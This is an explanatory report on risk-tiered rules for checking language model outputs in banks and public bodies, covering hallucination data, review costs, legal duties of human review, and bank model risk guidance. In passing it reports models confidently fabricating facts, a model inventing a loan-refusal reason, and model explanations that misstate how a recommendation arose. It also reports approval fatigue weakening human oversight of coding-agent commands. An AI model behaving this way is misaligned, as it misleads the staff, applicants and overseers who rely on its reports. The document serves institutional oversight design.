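# Risk-tiered rules for using language model outputs in institutions

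## What a gating rule is and what it decides

Banks, hospitals, law firms and government offices use language models, which are programs that write text in response to a request, to summarise meetings, answer questions from staff, draft letters and write code. A gating rule is an institution's written rule about what must happen to that output before anyone relies on it or another system acts on it. Some text can go straight into use, while other text needs a source that a reader can check, a second person's review, or a decision from someone with more authority. Each of these requirements is a gate. The law fixes a few of these choices, and banks' long practice of controlling statistical models offers a pattern for others, but an institution has to make most of them itself.

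### Fluent text that is sometimes wrong

A colleague who is unsure of a fact usually hesitates or writes vaguely, and readers adjust. Text from a language model gives far less warning. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) tested 17 models with programming requests for things that were impossible or did not exist, and sorted the resulting hallucinations (false content that a model presents as fact). Confident fabrications made up 66% of them. In 21% of cases the code ran and was wrong only in what it claimed to do, so a developer who checked only that it ran would have missed the error. The three models that hallucinated least hedged in 29% of their hallucinations, compared with 4% for the two oldest models, but this still left most of their errors unmarked.

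Part of the cause is how developers score their models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* points out that most scoreboards rank models by accuracy, which rewards guessing over admitting ignorance. In its 2025 example, the older model, o4-mini, answered 24% of a set of factual questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and almost never declined to answer. Its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy, but an office relying on it would have received nearly three times as many wrong answers.

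Models now get many more facts right, and the problem has shrunk but not gone away. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall, the most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, answered 68% of questions correctly. Its net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, was 46, so about 22% of its answers were wrong. When it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one about two-thirds of the time instead of declining. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, that rate was only 4%. The benchmark leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the 22% is not an estimate of the error rate for a task like summarising a meeting from its transcript.

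The error rate for a given office task is surprisingly hard to find out, and developers' own figures are an unreliable guide. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, used archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement to track the model's published hallucination rate, which went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2% in little more than a day. Two Stanford researchers complained that the technical documentation did not give the number of test items. The measured rate also depends on who or what checks for errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a five-country study of AI-written clinical notes in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of the notes and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes.

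Skilled professionals also miss errors in model outputs. Checking citations is part of a lawyer's job, yet *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes hallucinations in prominent law firms' court filings as late as April 2026. An institution therefore has to plan for errors that are hard to spot in the prose and whose exact rate it does not know.

### The four gates

A gating rule can assign an output to any of these:

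- Direct use: staff rely on the output with no check beforehand, though someone may check samples later.
- Citation: staff may use the output only if its claims point to sources that support them. A link to a real document that does not bear out the claim fails this gate.
- Independent review: a person or system that did not produce the output checks it and can reject it.
- Escalation: the output, or the decision that rests on it, passes to someone with more authority or expertise.

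Allowing direct use differs from having no rule because somebody has decided in writing that the institution can tolerate errors of this kind, and that person is accountable for the decision. An institution can also combine gates, for example by requiring citations in a draft and then having a reviewer open the cited sources.

An invented bank will serve as the running example. Each month its language models produce the following:

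| Use case | Monthly volume | Who bears an error first |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of internal meetings | 20,000 | Colleagues who rely on the notes |
| Answers to staff about bank policy | 10,000 | The employee who asked, then perhaps a customer |
| Draft replies to customer complaints | 4,000 | The customer who complained |
| Draft reasons for loan refusals | 500 | The applicant |
| Fee refunds of up to $100 | 3,000 | The customer, or the bank's own accounts |

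Each row is a use case, meaning one task that one system does for one set of users, with a stated purpose. A risk tier is a class of use cases that have the same gates because errors in them would do similar harm. The bank could perhaps assess five use cases individually, but it would need tiers for several hundred.

In the refunds row, unlike the others, the model's output is a payment. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as sending a message or moving money, rather than only producing text. The State of Oregon's *Responsible AI Usage Packet for agency comment* defines agentic AI more narrowly, as systems that pursue complex goals with limited human intervention. A program that only refunds fees hardly pursues complex goals, but it can pay out up to $300,000 a month, and that matters more than its sophistication when choosing a gate.

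### System, use case or single output

Rules differ in what they apply to, and many institutions start with the AI system. Georgia Tech's *AI Tool Approval Standard* (2026) puts each AI tool through a risk-based process involving specialists in cybersecurity, privacy and procurement. The GovAI Coalition's *AI Governance Handbook* (2025), a template for public agencies, gives procurement officers a checklist for recognising an AI system and reserves full review for medium- and high-risk systems. Such rules decide whether staff may use a tool, but they can do little more, since a bank might use the same approved model to write both meeting summaries and loan refusals.

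Attaching the rule to the use case separates those two tasks and lets staff know which gate applies before they start. But the risk usually varies within a use case. One complaint may be about a card that arrived late, while another alleges that a branch manager discriminated against the customer. One refund may be for $9, while another is the fifth $100 refund to the same account in a month.

To treat these differently, the rule has to apply to each output, and something must sort the outputs as they arrive. A limit on the amount is easy to apply correctly. Deciding whether a complaint alleges discrimination takes judgement, by a person or another model, and each mistake sends a draft through the wrong gate. An institution will probably want all three layers: approval of the system before it is used, a default gate for the use case, and a few triggers that move individual outputs to a stricter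 gate.

### Flat and tiered rules

A flat rule gives every output the same gate. The US state of Georgia comes close to having one. The Georgia Technology Authority's *Mitigating the Risks of Generative AI*, a rubric for state employees, calls for a human to review an AI system's inputs and outputs at every stage of use. It also rules out autonomous decisions by AI, which would exclude the invented bank's refund agent. The authority's binding standard, *Generative AI Responsible Use* (2025), took effect for executive branch agencies on 1 July 2025. It requires "qualified personnel" to review and validate all generated content before any official use.

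Staff can remember a flat rule, and nobody can avoid it by placing a risky task in a lenient category. But the rule is less strict than it sounds, because the review need not involve a second person. The standard defines qualified personnel as employees who know the subject and would have been responsible for the content if there had been no AI tool. Often that will be the same employee who typed the request.

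Georgia's standard opens by requiring review of everything, but it also varies its rules by risk. It calls for review workflows "especially" in moderate- and high-risk use cases, although it defines only the high-risk ones: those that could affect legal rights, access to benefits, public safety or public trust. A traffic-light table covers common uses. Staff may have a model summarise meeting notes, for instance, but may not issue an unreviewed summary as an official record. Agencies may also use chatbots to support answers to the public's frequent questions, provided they monitor performance and offer a route to a human. Unless staff have written the answers in advance, a chatbot's reply reaches a member of the public before any employee can read it, so the table in effect allows direct use with monitoring afterwards. This exception to the review requirement seems sensible, but the authority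 would have done better to state it as one. The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) does state its exception, accepting sampling as sufficient review for some repetitive processes and requiring more for higher-risk uses.

A tiered rule sets stricter gates for uses likely to do more harm, an idea older than language models. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the self-regulatory body for US broker-dealers, sorts its members' written communications by audience. Under FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public*, a message to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days is a retail communication. A registered principal, a supervisor with a FINRA qualification, must approve it before use. A message to 25 or fewer is correspondence, which the firm supervises and reviews but need not approve in advance. For messages only to institutional investors, the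 firm writes its own review procedures. If those procedures do not require advance review of every message, the firm must train its staff in them and check afterwards that staff follow them.

Audience size is a rough but useful proxy for harm because anyone can count it before sending a message. It can mislead, though, since one bad recommendation to 20 retirees can do more damage than a holiday greeting to 20,000 customers. The rule corrects for this by exempting retail messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote the firm's products. It also exempts posts in interactive online forums.

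FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (July 2026) proposes to drop mandatory prior approval of retail communications and let each firm decide which ones need it, partly because AI can generate messages at a speed and volume that make the present requirement hard to apply. Firms would weigh eight factors, including the complexity of the product, the experience of whoever prepared the message, and any history of problems. The comment period closed on 11 September 2026, and the approval requirement remains in force unless FINRA adopts the change.

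The notice contains some of the few large-scale figures on what prior approval achieves. From 2023 to 2025, FINRA's staff reviewed 4,501 communications that firms had filed before first use and found 24% noncompliant. Of 172,898 filed after first use, 10% were noncompliant. Since a principal must approve a communication before the firm files it, all of these should already have passed human review. The figures don't show how many bad drafts the principals stopped or how serious the remaining faults were, so they don't prove that approval is useless, but they do show that it doesn't guarantee compliance. Firms in their first year made 1,295 of the filings before use, and 889 of those were noncompliant, which is about four fifths of all the noncompliant filings in that group. A supervisor with limited time would do well to focus on communications from first-year firms.

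The International Council for Derivative Trading supports the proposal in its *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14*, arguing that uniform approval gives every message the same attention regardless of risk. Gupta, a model risk specialist writing in a personal capacity, argues in another *Comment On Regulatory Notice 26-14* that the whole debate is misplaced because what matters is whether a firm can demonstrate control over the system that produces the messages. This argument is persuasive at high volumes, where nobody can read every message. But even a well-controlled system produces some bad outputs, and its average accuracy doesn't help an applicant who receives a mistaken refusal letter.

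### What checking costs

Suppose the invented bank adopted a flat rule that a person must review every output, and each review took five minutes. Reviewing its 37,500 monthly outputs would take 3,125 hours, the work of about 20 full-time staff. More than half of that time would go to meeting summaries and a little over 1% to reasons for loan refusals.

Suppose also that 2% of outputs are wrong in every use case and that reviewers detect half of the wrong outputs, a catch rate of one half. (All these numbers are made up for illustration.) With N outputs, an error rate e and a catch rate c, N × e × (1 − c) errors get through. For the whole bank that is 375 a month, compared with 750 without review. If each review takes time t, staff spend t / (e × c) per error caught, which here is 500 minutes, or a bit more than eight hours.

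The last formula does not depend on the volume N. Catching a wrong summary takes the bank the same eight hours as catching a false reason for refusing a loan, so which is the better use of time depends only on the harm each error would do. Real tasks would also differ in e, c and t. Reasons for refusal probably take longer than five minutes to check, and people who attended a meeting may correct its summary without a separate review.

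The catch rate also falls as people review more outputs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask its user's permission by default before running commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stopped paying close attention to what they approved. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone is weak evidence of inattention. A test that the third-party blog Hyrax reports from Anthropic's data is stronger evidence. People blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for replacing the prompts with an automatic check, so it had an interest in the result, and approving commands is not the same work as reading letters.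 Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's answer when other evidence shows it is wrong, would also lower the catch rate.

If the catch rate of the bank's reviewers fell in that proportion, each error caught would take about 28 hours of review instead of eight. And if the same people read everything, they would be tired from reading 20,000 meeting summaries when they checked the 500 loan refusals. A flat rule can therefore weaken the check on the outputs that most need it.

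Too little checking can also become normal. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) observes that double-checking can use up the hours the tool saved, which tempts busy staff to skip it. It cites research from March 2026 on service workers who failed to validate AI-generated content, mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors.

On the figures above, moving meeting summaries to direct use would free about 1,670 hours a month and let through about 200 more wrong summaries. Whether the bank should accept that depends on what the summaries are for. A few mistakes are acceptable in notes that remind attendees what was said, but minutes that an auditor will later treat as the record of a decision are a different use case, even if the same model writes both.

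## Outputs for which the law requires a human decision or review

For some outputs, the law requires a human decision or review, so an institution cannot set the level of review by weighing harm against staff time. The people writing the rules have to identify these cases first. The laws differ in what a person must do and who can get an exemption, but they differ most in what triggers the duty. In Canada's federal government, the duty applies if a system contributes anything to a decision about a person, while under the main European rule on automated decisions, it no longer applies once a human takes a real part in the decision.

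### Canada's four impact levels

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* is the fullest example of a government's tiered rules. It covers any system that makes or supports an administrative decision, which is an official decision affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the directive applies even when an officer makes the final decision, if the system gives the officer a summary, score or recommendation it has produced. The directive therefore covers a language model that summarises an applicant's file so that an officer can judge eligibility, but not one that summarises an unclassified news article for colleagues.

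The directive applies to some modest tools. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) presents an impact assessment for an assistant that answers pay advisers' questions with summaries of the pay rules and links to the original documents. The invented bank's answers to staff about policy are similar, but the directive binds only federal departments.

Before launch, the department fills in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, which has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation. The risk answers give a raw score of up to 169. Up to 55 of those points come from the data the system uses and up to 52 from its possible effects on people, while the type of decision accounts for only 8. The answers about mitigation, such as consultation, audit trails and appeals, earn up to 77 points. If a project earns at least 80% of the mitigation points,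 the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The resulting score, as a percentage of the maximum raw score, determines the impact level.

That deduction can lower a project's level. A project with a raw score of 95, or 56% of the maximum, is at level III. With 62 or more mitigation points, its score falls to about 81, or 48%, and it drops to level II, where no human has to make the final decision. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option whenever they don't know an answer, which makes a poorly understood system look safer. The government licenses the questionnaire for reuse, and a bank that adopted it would do better to give unknown answers the highest score.

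The levels carry these requirements in the directive's 2023 text, which the government has since amended:

| Level and score | Likely effects of the decision | Who may make the final decision | Peer review before launch | Explanation | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I (0–25%) | Little or none, reversible and brief | The system | None | Published, for common results | None |
| II (26–50%) | Moderate, likely reversible, short-term | The system | At least one expert | Also given to each client who is refused | None |
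| III (51–75%) | High, hard to reverse, ongoing | A human | At least one expert | As at level II | Deputy head of the department |
| IV (76–100%) | Very high, irreversible, perpetual | A human | At least two experts | As at level II | Treasury Board |

A human must approve each decision only at level III and above. At level II, the department checks the system before launch and explains refusals afterwards, but nobody has to see a decision before it takes effect. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* scored a system that helps staff prioritise active claims at 30 and placed it at level I, so the system may operate without direct human involvement. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* placed a prototype AI assistant, meant to help clear a backlog of pay cases, at level II.

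At levels III and IV, the 2023 text requires "specific human intervention points" before the final decision but does not define what the person must do at them. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that people review the system's recommendations for accuracy and appropriateness and be able to override them. It also proposed that departments record overrides and complaints and use them to find faults. An institution drafting its own rule could usefully copy this wording, because "a human decides" is hard to audit unless somebody has written down what deciding involves.

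In the Canadian scheme, peer reviewers assess the system before launch, not individual outputs. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* calls for experts with at least five years' relevant experience, or an equivalent mix of education and experience. They must disclose conflicts of interest, and the guide recommends choosing them from outside the department. They first check the questionnaire answers and confirm the impact level. If they find discrepancies, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. The department must then publish the review, or a plain-language summary, before launch.

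Peer review is the scheme's best protection against a department scoring its own project too leniently. But level I projects don't need peer review, so a system that belongs at level III but is scored at level I avoids it.

The directive does not cover some bodies and systems, including the Canada Revenue Agency, national security systems, and systems from before April 2020 that no one has significantly modified. An upgrade to a system's analytical capabilities counts as a significant modification, so replacing an old language model with a much more capable one probably brings the system into scope. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask a government-wide review board for an exception. It has to explain why in writing and get approval from both the official responsible for the project and its own chief information officer.

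### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, works from a list of uses instead of a score. Its Annex III names uses such as recruitment, education and assessing people's creditworthiness, and a system intended for one of them normally counts as high-risk. Article 6(3) gives providers, the companies that develop these systems, a way out if a system poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must do at least one of the following:

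- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detect patterns in earlier human decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that falls under Annex III.

The provider must document its reasoning before the system goes on the market. Systems that profile people cannot use the exemption. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate things such as a person's finances or behaviour.

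Suppose the invented bank also lent to people in the EU. A model that corrects the grammar in a loan officer's finished assessment would probably qualify for the exemption. A model that reads an applicant's bank statements and describes how reliably she pays her bills evaluates her finances, even if the description seems like preparation, so it very likely counts as profiling and stays high-risk.

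Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer (the institution using the system) must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Under Article 27, a bank must assess the impact on fundamental rights before it deploys a credit-scoring system.

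None of these articles generally requires a person to approve each output. A human on the loop, who watches a running system and can step in, may be enough, depending on the risk. But for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database, the Act forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum authorities where it would be disproportionate.

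These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July and delayed many of them, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Stand-alone systems on the Annex III list now have until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. AI embedded in products that other EU laws regulate has until 2 August 2028. Shumaker's *EU AI Act* (2026) lists credit scoring among the uses with the December 2027 date. A bank that waited until then to start preparing would be taking a risk, because training overseers and setting up logs takes time, and EU data protection law already applies to the same decisions.

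### US agencies, Colorado and insurers

US federal agencies follow M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget. It classifies AI as high-impact when the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to credit or housing, or health and safety. As in Canada, involving a human in the decision does not change the classification.

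For high-impact uses, agencies must test the system before deployment, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. They must also give affected people access to human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Under the memorandum, each agency decides what oversight is suitable, so one agency might have a person approve every output and another might only check samples.

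Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put these practices in place, but an agency's chief AI officer can waive any of them for a particular system. The officer must determine in writing that the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must also report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget and reassess it every year. Private institutions would benefit from handling exceptions to their own rules the same way, since an exception without a named owner or a review date tends to become permanent.

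Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, relies mainly on rights that people can use after a decision has gone against them. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The National Law Review takes this to mean tools that play a meaningful role in decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care. Institutions must tell people about the tool, explain adverse outcomes, let people correct their data and offer meaningful human review (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). The law replaces a broader 2024 act that never took effect, and drops that act's requirements for formal risk programmes and impact assessments. It applies to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it.

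Review after the decision takes far less work than reviewing every output, because only some people will ask for it. But it doesn't help an applicant who accepts a mistaken refusal, and an applicant who doesn't know that the system misread her income has little reason to complain. The explanation of the decision therefore has to be good enough for her to spot the error.

Insurance regulators are mostly still gathering information. The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which coordinates US state regulators, has drawn up an AI Systems Evaluation Tool, and twelve states agreed to pilot it in 2026. Its four parts cover how much AI an insurer uses, how the insurer governs it, the details of its high-risk systems, and the data behind its models. The tool helps examiners ask questions but does not itself require a human to decide anything.

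Some state statutes require a human to make or review certain decisions. California's SB 1120, for example, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, so a health insurer there cannot leave that denial to a model.

### Reasons for refusing credit

The invented bank's 500 monthly loan refusals are subject to a much older duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to notify an applicant of a refusal, usually within 30 days of receiving a completed application. The lender must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. Saying that the applicant fell short of the bank's internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. Under the official commentary, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered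 and include every principal one, even if the applicant would find its relevance puzzling.

This duty applies whether a person or a program refused the loan. It requires only that the reasons in the letter be true and specific, not that anyone read the letter before it goes out.

A language model can easily break this rule in a well-written letter. Suppose the bank's scoring system refuses a loan because the applicant has high debts for her income and has been in her job for only four months. A model that drafts the letter might add "limited credit history", a common reason for refusal that the system didn't use in this case. An employee who checks only whether the letter is polite and plausible will miss the error. To catch it, the employee has to compare each reason in the letter with the factors that the scoring system recorded when it made the decision.

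The bank therefore needs that record before it adds a reviewer. The safest design would have an ordinary program insert the recorded reasons from a list of approved wordings and have the language model write only the surrounding text. If the model must phrase the reasons itself, each one should cite an entry in the record, which makes this a citation gate with the bank's own decision file as the source. A second person should then compare each reason with its entry. Even at ten minutes a letter, checking all 500 would take about 83 hours a month, or roughly half of one employee's time, far less than the 1,670 hours that a flat rule would spend on meeting summaries.

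The problem is harder if a language model also recommended the refusal. When asked why, the model generates an explanation that may not match what produced the recommendation. A bank that cannot establish the real reasons cannot meet the duty, however carefully its staff read the letter. For this reason alone, a bank should be wary of letting a language model recommend refusals based on a free-form reading of the file.

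Regulation B excuses an inadvertent error in a notice, meaning a mechanical, electronic or clerical error that the lender did not intend. The lender must show that the error happened despite procedures reasonably adapted to avoid it. A written gating rule, with records that staff followed it, would help to show this. It is doubtful that an invented reason counts as an electronic error, so a lender shouldn't rely on this defence. Bank supervisors' guidance on models sets further expectations.

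### When a person signs but the system decides

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. As Sourcepoint explains, an institution may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or the law authorises them. In the first two cases, it must also let the person obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Article 22 doesn't apply if a human weighs other factors as well as the system's recommendation. This gives institutions a reason to name an employee as the decision-maker in every case, even when the system alone determines the outcome.

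In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates scores predicting whether people will meet their payment obligations. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse consumer loans in almost all cases.

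The Court did not set a percentage for "draws strongly". De Cooman examines four legal controversies in light of the judgment, including the difference between nominal and effective human control. The Court was also worried about a gap in protection, since the lender might not know how the score worked and the agency could deny having decided anything. That gap is smaller when a bank builds its own model. It seems reasonable to apply the ruling to in-house scores too, but a bank could dispute this.

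In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated decisions about its drivers. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French regulator that worked with the Dutch one, Uber's systems deactivated accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings with a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber told Reuters that its policies include human reviews and that it would appeal (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). A policy of human review does not show that anyone reviewed a particular driver's case, so an institution in Uber's position needs records of individual reviews.

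Regulators count a review as a real decision when the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the outcome and considers all the relevant data, according to Cutter Consortium's summary. The Dutch authority's final guidance of July 2025 also requires the reviewer to consider relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. In its earlier draft, the authority argued that reviewers must also use their power to overrule when a case warrants it, according to PPC Land. By these standards, a loan officer who sees only a score and has one minute to sign does not make the decision. She may well make it if she has the applicant's file and enough time, and can disagree without penalty, even if she usually agrees with the score.

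An auditor can learn little about how carefully a reviewer works from her rate of agreement with the model alone. Suppose the model recommends 500 refusals and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer who caught every error would agree with the model 98% of the time, one who caught half would agree 99% of the time, and one who approved everything unread would agree 100% of the time. The three would be hard to tell apart by these rates, and the differences would be even smaller with a more accurate model.

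EDPS (2026), a checklist from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, recommends tracking both how often reviewers override the system and how many errors they detect. The second figure is much more informative, but the bank can calculate it only if it has another way to find errors, such as having specialists re-examine a sample of the refusals that reviewers approved. The bank should also log what each reviewer opened and for how long. A reviewer can satisfy the legal test and still miss most of the errors.

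Agents make the test harder to pass. Burges Salmon, writing about the UK's 2025 reform of data protection law, expects reviewers to struggle to oversee an autonomous agent's whole decision process independently and to provide evidence of meaningful involvement. An agent may have searched the files, chosen which facts to report and drafted the conclusion before a person sees anything, so a reviewer who reads only the agent's summary can't tell what it left out.

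Canada's directive and M-25-21 avoid part of this problem because they apply whether or not a human takes part. But the problem still arises at Canada's level III, where a human must make the final decision, because a tired officer can approve recommendations mechanically.

The table gives the position in December 2026:

| Regime | Trigger | Required gate | Current status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | A federal system makes or supports an administrative decision | Human final decision at levels III and IV; peer review from level II | In force; amended since 2023 |
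| EU AI Act | High-risk use, unless Article 6(3) exempts it | Competent human oversight; two people confirm remote biometric matches | Applies from 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (products) |
| GDPR Article 22 | Solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | Banned without an exception; human intervention on request under consent or contract | In force |
| M-25-21 | AI output is a principal basis for a high-impact federal decision | Suitable human oversight; human review and appeal where appropriate | Deadline for the required practices passed on 3 April 2026 |
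| Colorado SB 26-189 | Automated tool materially influences a consequential decision | Explanation and meaningful human review after an adverse outcome | Applies from 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit delays it |
| NAIC evaluation tool | A state examiner asks an insurer about its AI | None; the insurer supplies information | Piloted in 2026 |
| Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B | A US lender refuses credit | Specific, accurate reasons; no human review required | In force |

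## How bank regulators and banks tier and check models

Large banks check the model that produces their credit scores instead of reviewing each score before a loan officer uses it. There are too many scores to review, and a person looking at a score of 640 couldn't tell whether it was right. Banks list, tier, test and monitor the models they rely on, both before using them and at intervals afterwards, a practice they call model risk management. If a model passes enough tests, the bank can use its outputs without reviewing each one. But banks developed those tests for models that produce numbers, and some of the tests work poorly on models that write text such as letters.

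### From inventory to audit

The *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which bankers call SR 11-7 after its Federal Reserve number, was the standard US text for 15 years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in April 2011. The guidance defines model risk as the potential for harm from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs. A sound model can therefore create model risk if a bank uses it for the wrong task, such as scoring small businesses with a model built from the records of salaried borrowers.

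SR 11-7 sets out principles, and banks turned them into a routine. For the invented bank's credit-scoring model, it would go roughly like this:

1. The bank enters the model in an inventory, with its owner, its purpose and any restrictions on its use. The inventory also covers models in development and models recently retired.
2. The bank assigns the model a tier by its materiality, meaning how much depends on it. SR 11-7 doesn't prescribe tiers, but it calls for more rigour where a failure would do the bank more harm. A model that decides who gets a loan belongs in the top tier, and one that forecasts demand for stationery belongs in the bottom one.
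3. People outside the development team validate the model. They examine its theory and data, check that the software does what the documentation describes, and compare its predictions with what later happened.
4. A senior risk officer or committee approves the model for stated uses, for example personal loans of up to $50,000. If validation is unfinished, the approval can be temporary, with tighter limits and a deadline.
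5. The model's owner monitors it, because borrowers and the economy change. The owner also tracks how often staff override its outputs.
6. Internal audit checks that everyone carried out the other steps. It doesn't repeat the validation.

Banks get much of their assurance about a model from back-testing, which means comparing its predictions with outcomes. If a model predicts that 4% of 1,000 borrowers will default within a year, about 40 should default. If 80 do, the bank knows the model is badly wrong without having to review individual scores.

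SR 11-7 treats a high rate of overrides as a sign that the model may need rebuilding, and the same applies to language models. If the invented bank's complaints staff rewrite most of the drafts they receive, the bank should fix or withdraw the drafting system before considering more reviewers.

### Effective challenge and the London Whale

The guiding principle of SR 11-7 is effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get them fixed. They need an incentive to look for faults, which is hard to maintain if their pay depends on the model's approval. They also need the technical skill to find them and enough influence to make the developers act.

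In January 2012, nine months after the guidance came out, JPMorgan Chase's model review group approved one of the best-known bad models in banking. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested spare deposits, held a huge portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Other traders nicknamed one of its staff the London Whale because his positions were so large.

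The office had to keep its value at risk below a limit. Value at risk is an estimate of the most a portfolio should lose on all but the worst days, which for JPMorgan meant the worst 5%. In January 2012 the office was over its limit. It then switched to a new model, and its reported value at risk fell from $132 million to $66 million, according to the 2013 report of the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The traders kept adding to their positions, and the portfolio lost at least $6.2 billion that year.

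JPMorgan's own task force described the approval in a January 2013 report. The model's developer had never built a value-at-risk model before. The calculation ran on a series of spreadsheets, and staff copied data from one to the next by hand. The reviewers noticed that this was prone to error but approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the process. They then did not make sure that it had, and they required only limited back-testing.

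After the losses, the bank found that one formula divided the change in a rate by the sum of the old and new rates, instead of by their average as the developer had intended. If a rate rose from 100 to 110, the spreadsheet recorded a change of 4.8% instead of 9.5%. The task force concluded that this error probably halved the volatility the model measured, and so lowered its value-at-risk estimate.

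The reviewers were able to spot the weakness, but they lacked influence, or the will to use it. The office was over its limit and wanted the new model quickly, and the task force found some evidence that the reviewers had hurried as a result. Their condition was ineffective because nobody was going to switch the model off if the office failed to meet it. Any institution that approves a use case "subject to" later improvements runs the same risk. Such an approval should expire on a set date unless the owner shows that the improvements are in place.

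The case also suggests testing changes most carefully when they benefit whoever proposes them. A new model that halves a team's measured risk just when the team has breached its limit deserves more testing than one that doubles it. If the invented bank's complaints department reported that its drafts were now good enough to send unread, someone outside the department should choose the test cases.

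The spreadsheet does not explain the whole loss, however. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012. Managers who ignored or explained away so many warnings might well have done the same with a correct value-at-risk figure.

### What changed in April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) replaced the 2011 guidance. The Federal Reserve issued the new guidance as SR 26-2, and the OCC issued it as Bulletin 2026-13, with *Model Risk Management* (2026) as the cover note. The new guidance keeps the main activities, including validation, monitoring and governance, but narrows what they apply to.

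Regulators now define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not include "complex". The new one excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules without applying such theories. JPMorgan's spreadsheets would still be covered because they implemented a statistical model, but a bank might easily misread the exclusion and leave out something similar.

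The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It may also matter to smaller banks that use many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The OCC had already told community banks in 2025 that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

Like SR 11-7, the new text is guidance and not a regulation, but it states explicitly that it sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism just for not complying with it. Supervisors can still act against a bank for breaking the law or for unsafe practices.

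For anyone writing rules about language models, the biggest change in SR 26-2 is that it excludes generative AI and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks still have to control these tools. American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* quotes the passage that leaves each bank to set controls for tools outside the guidance's scope through its own risk management and governance practices.

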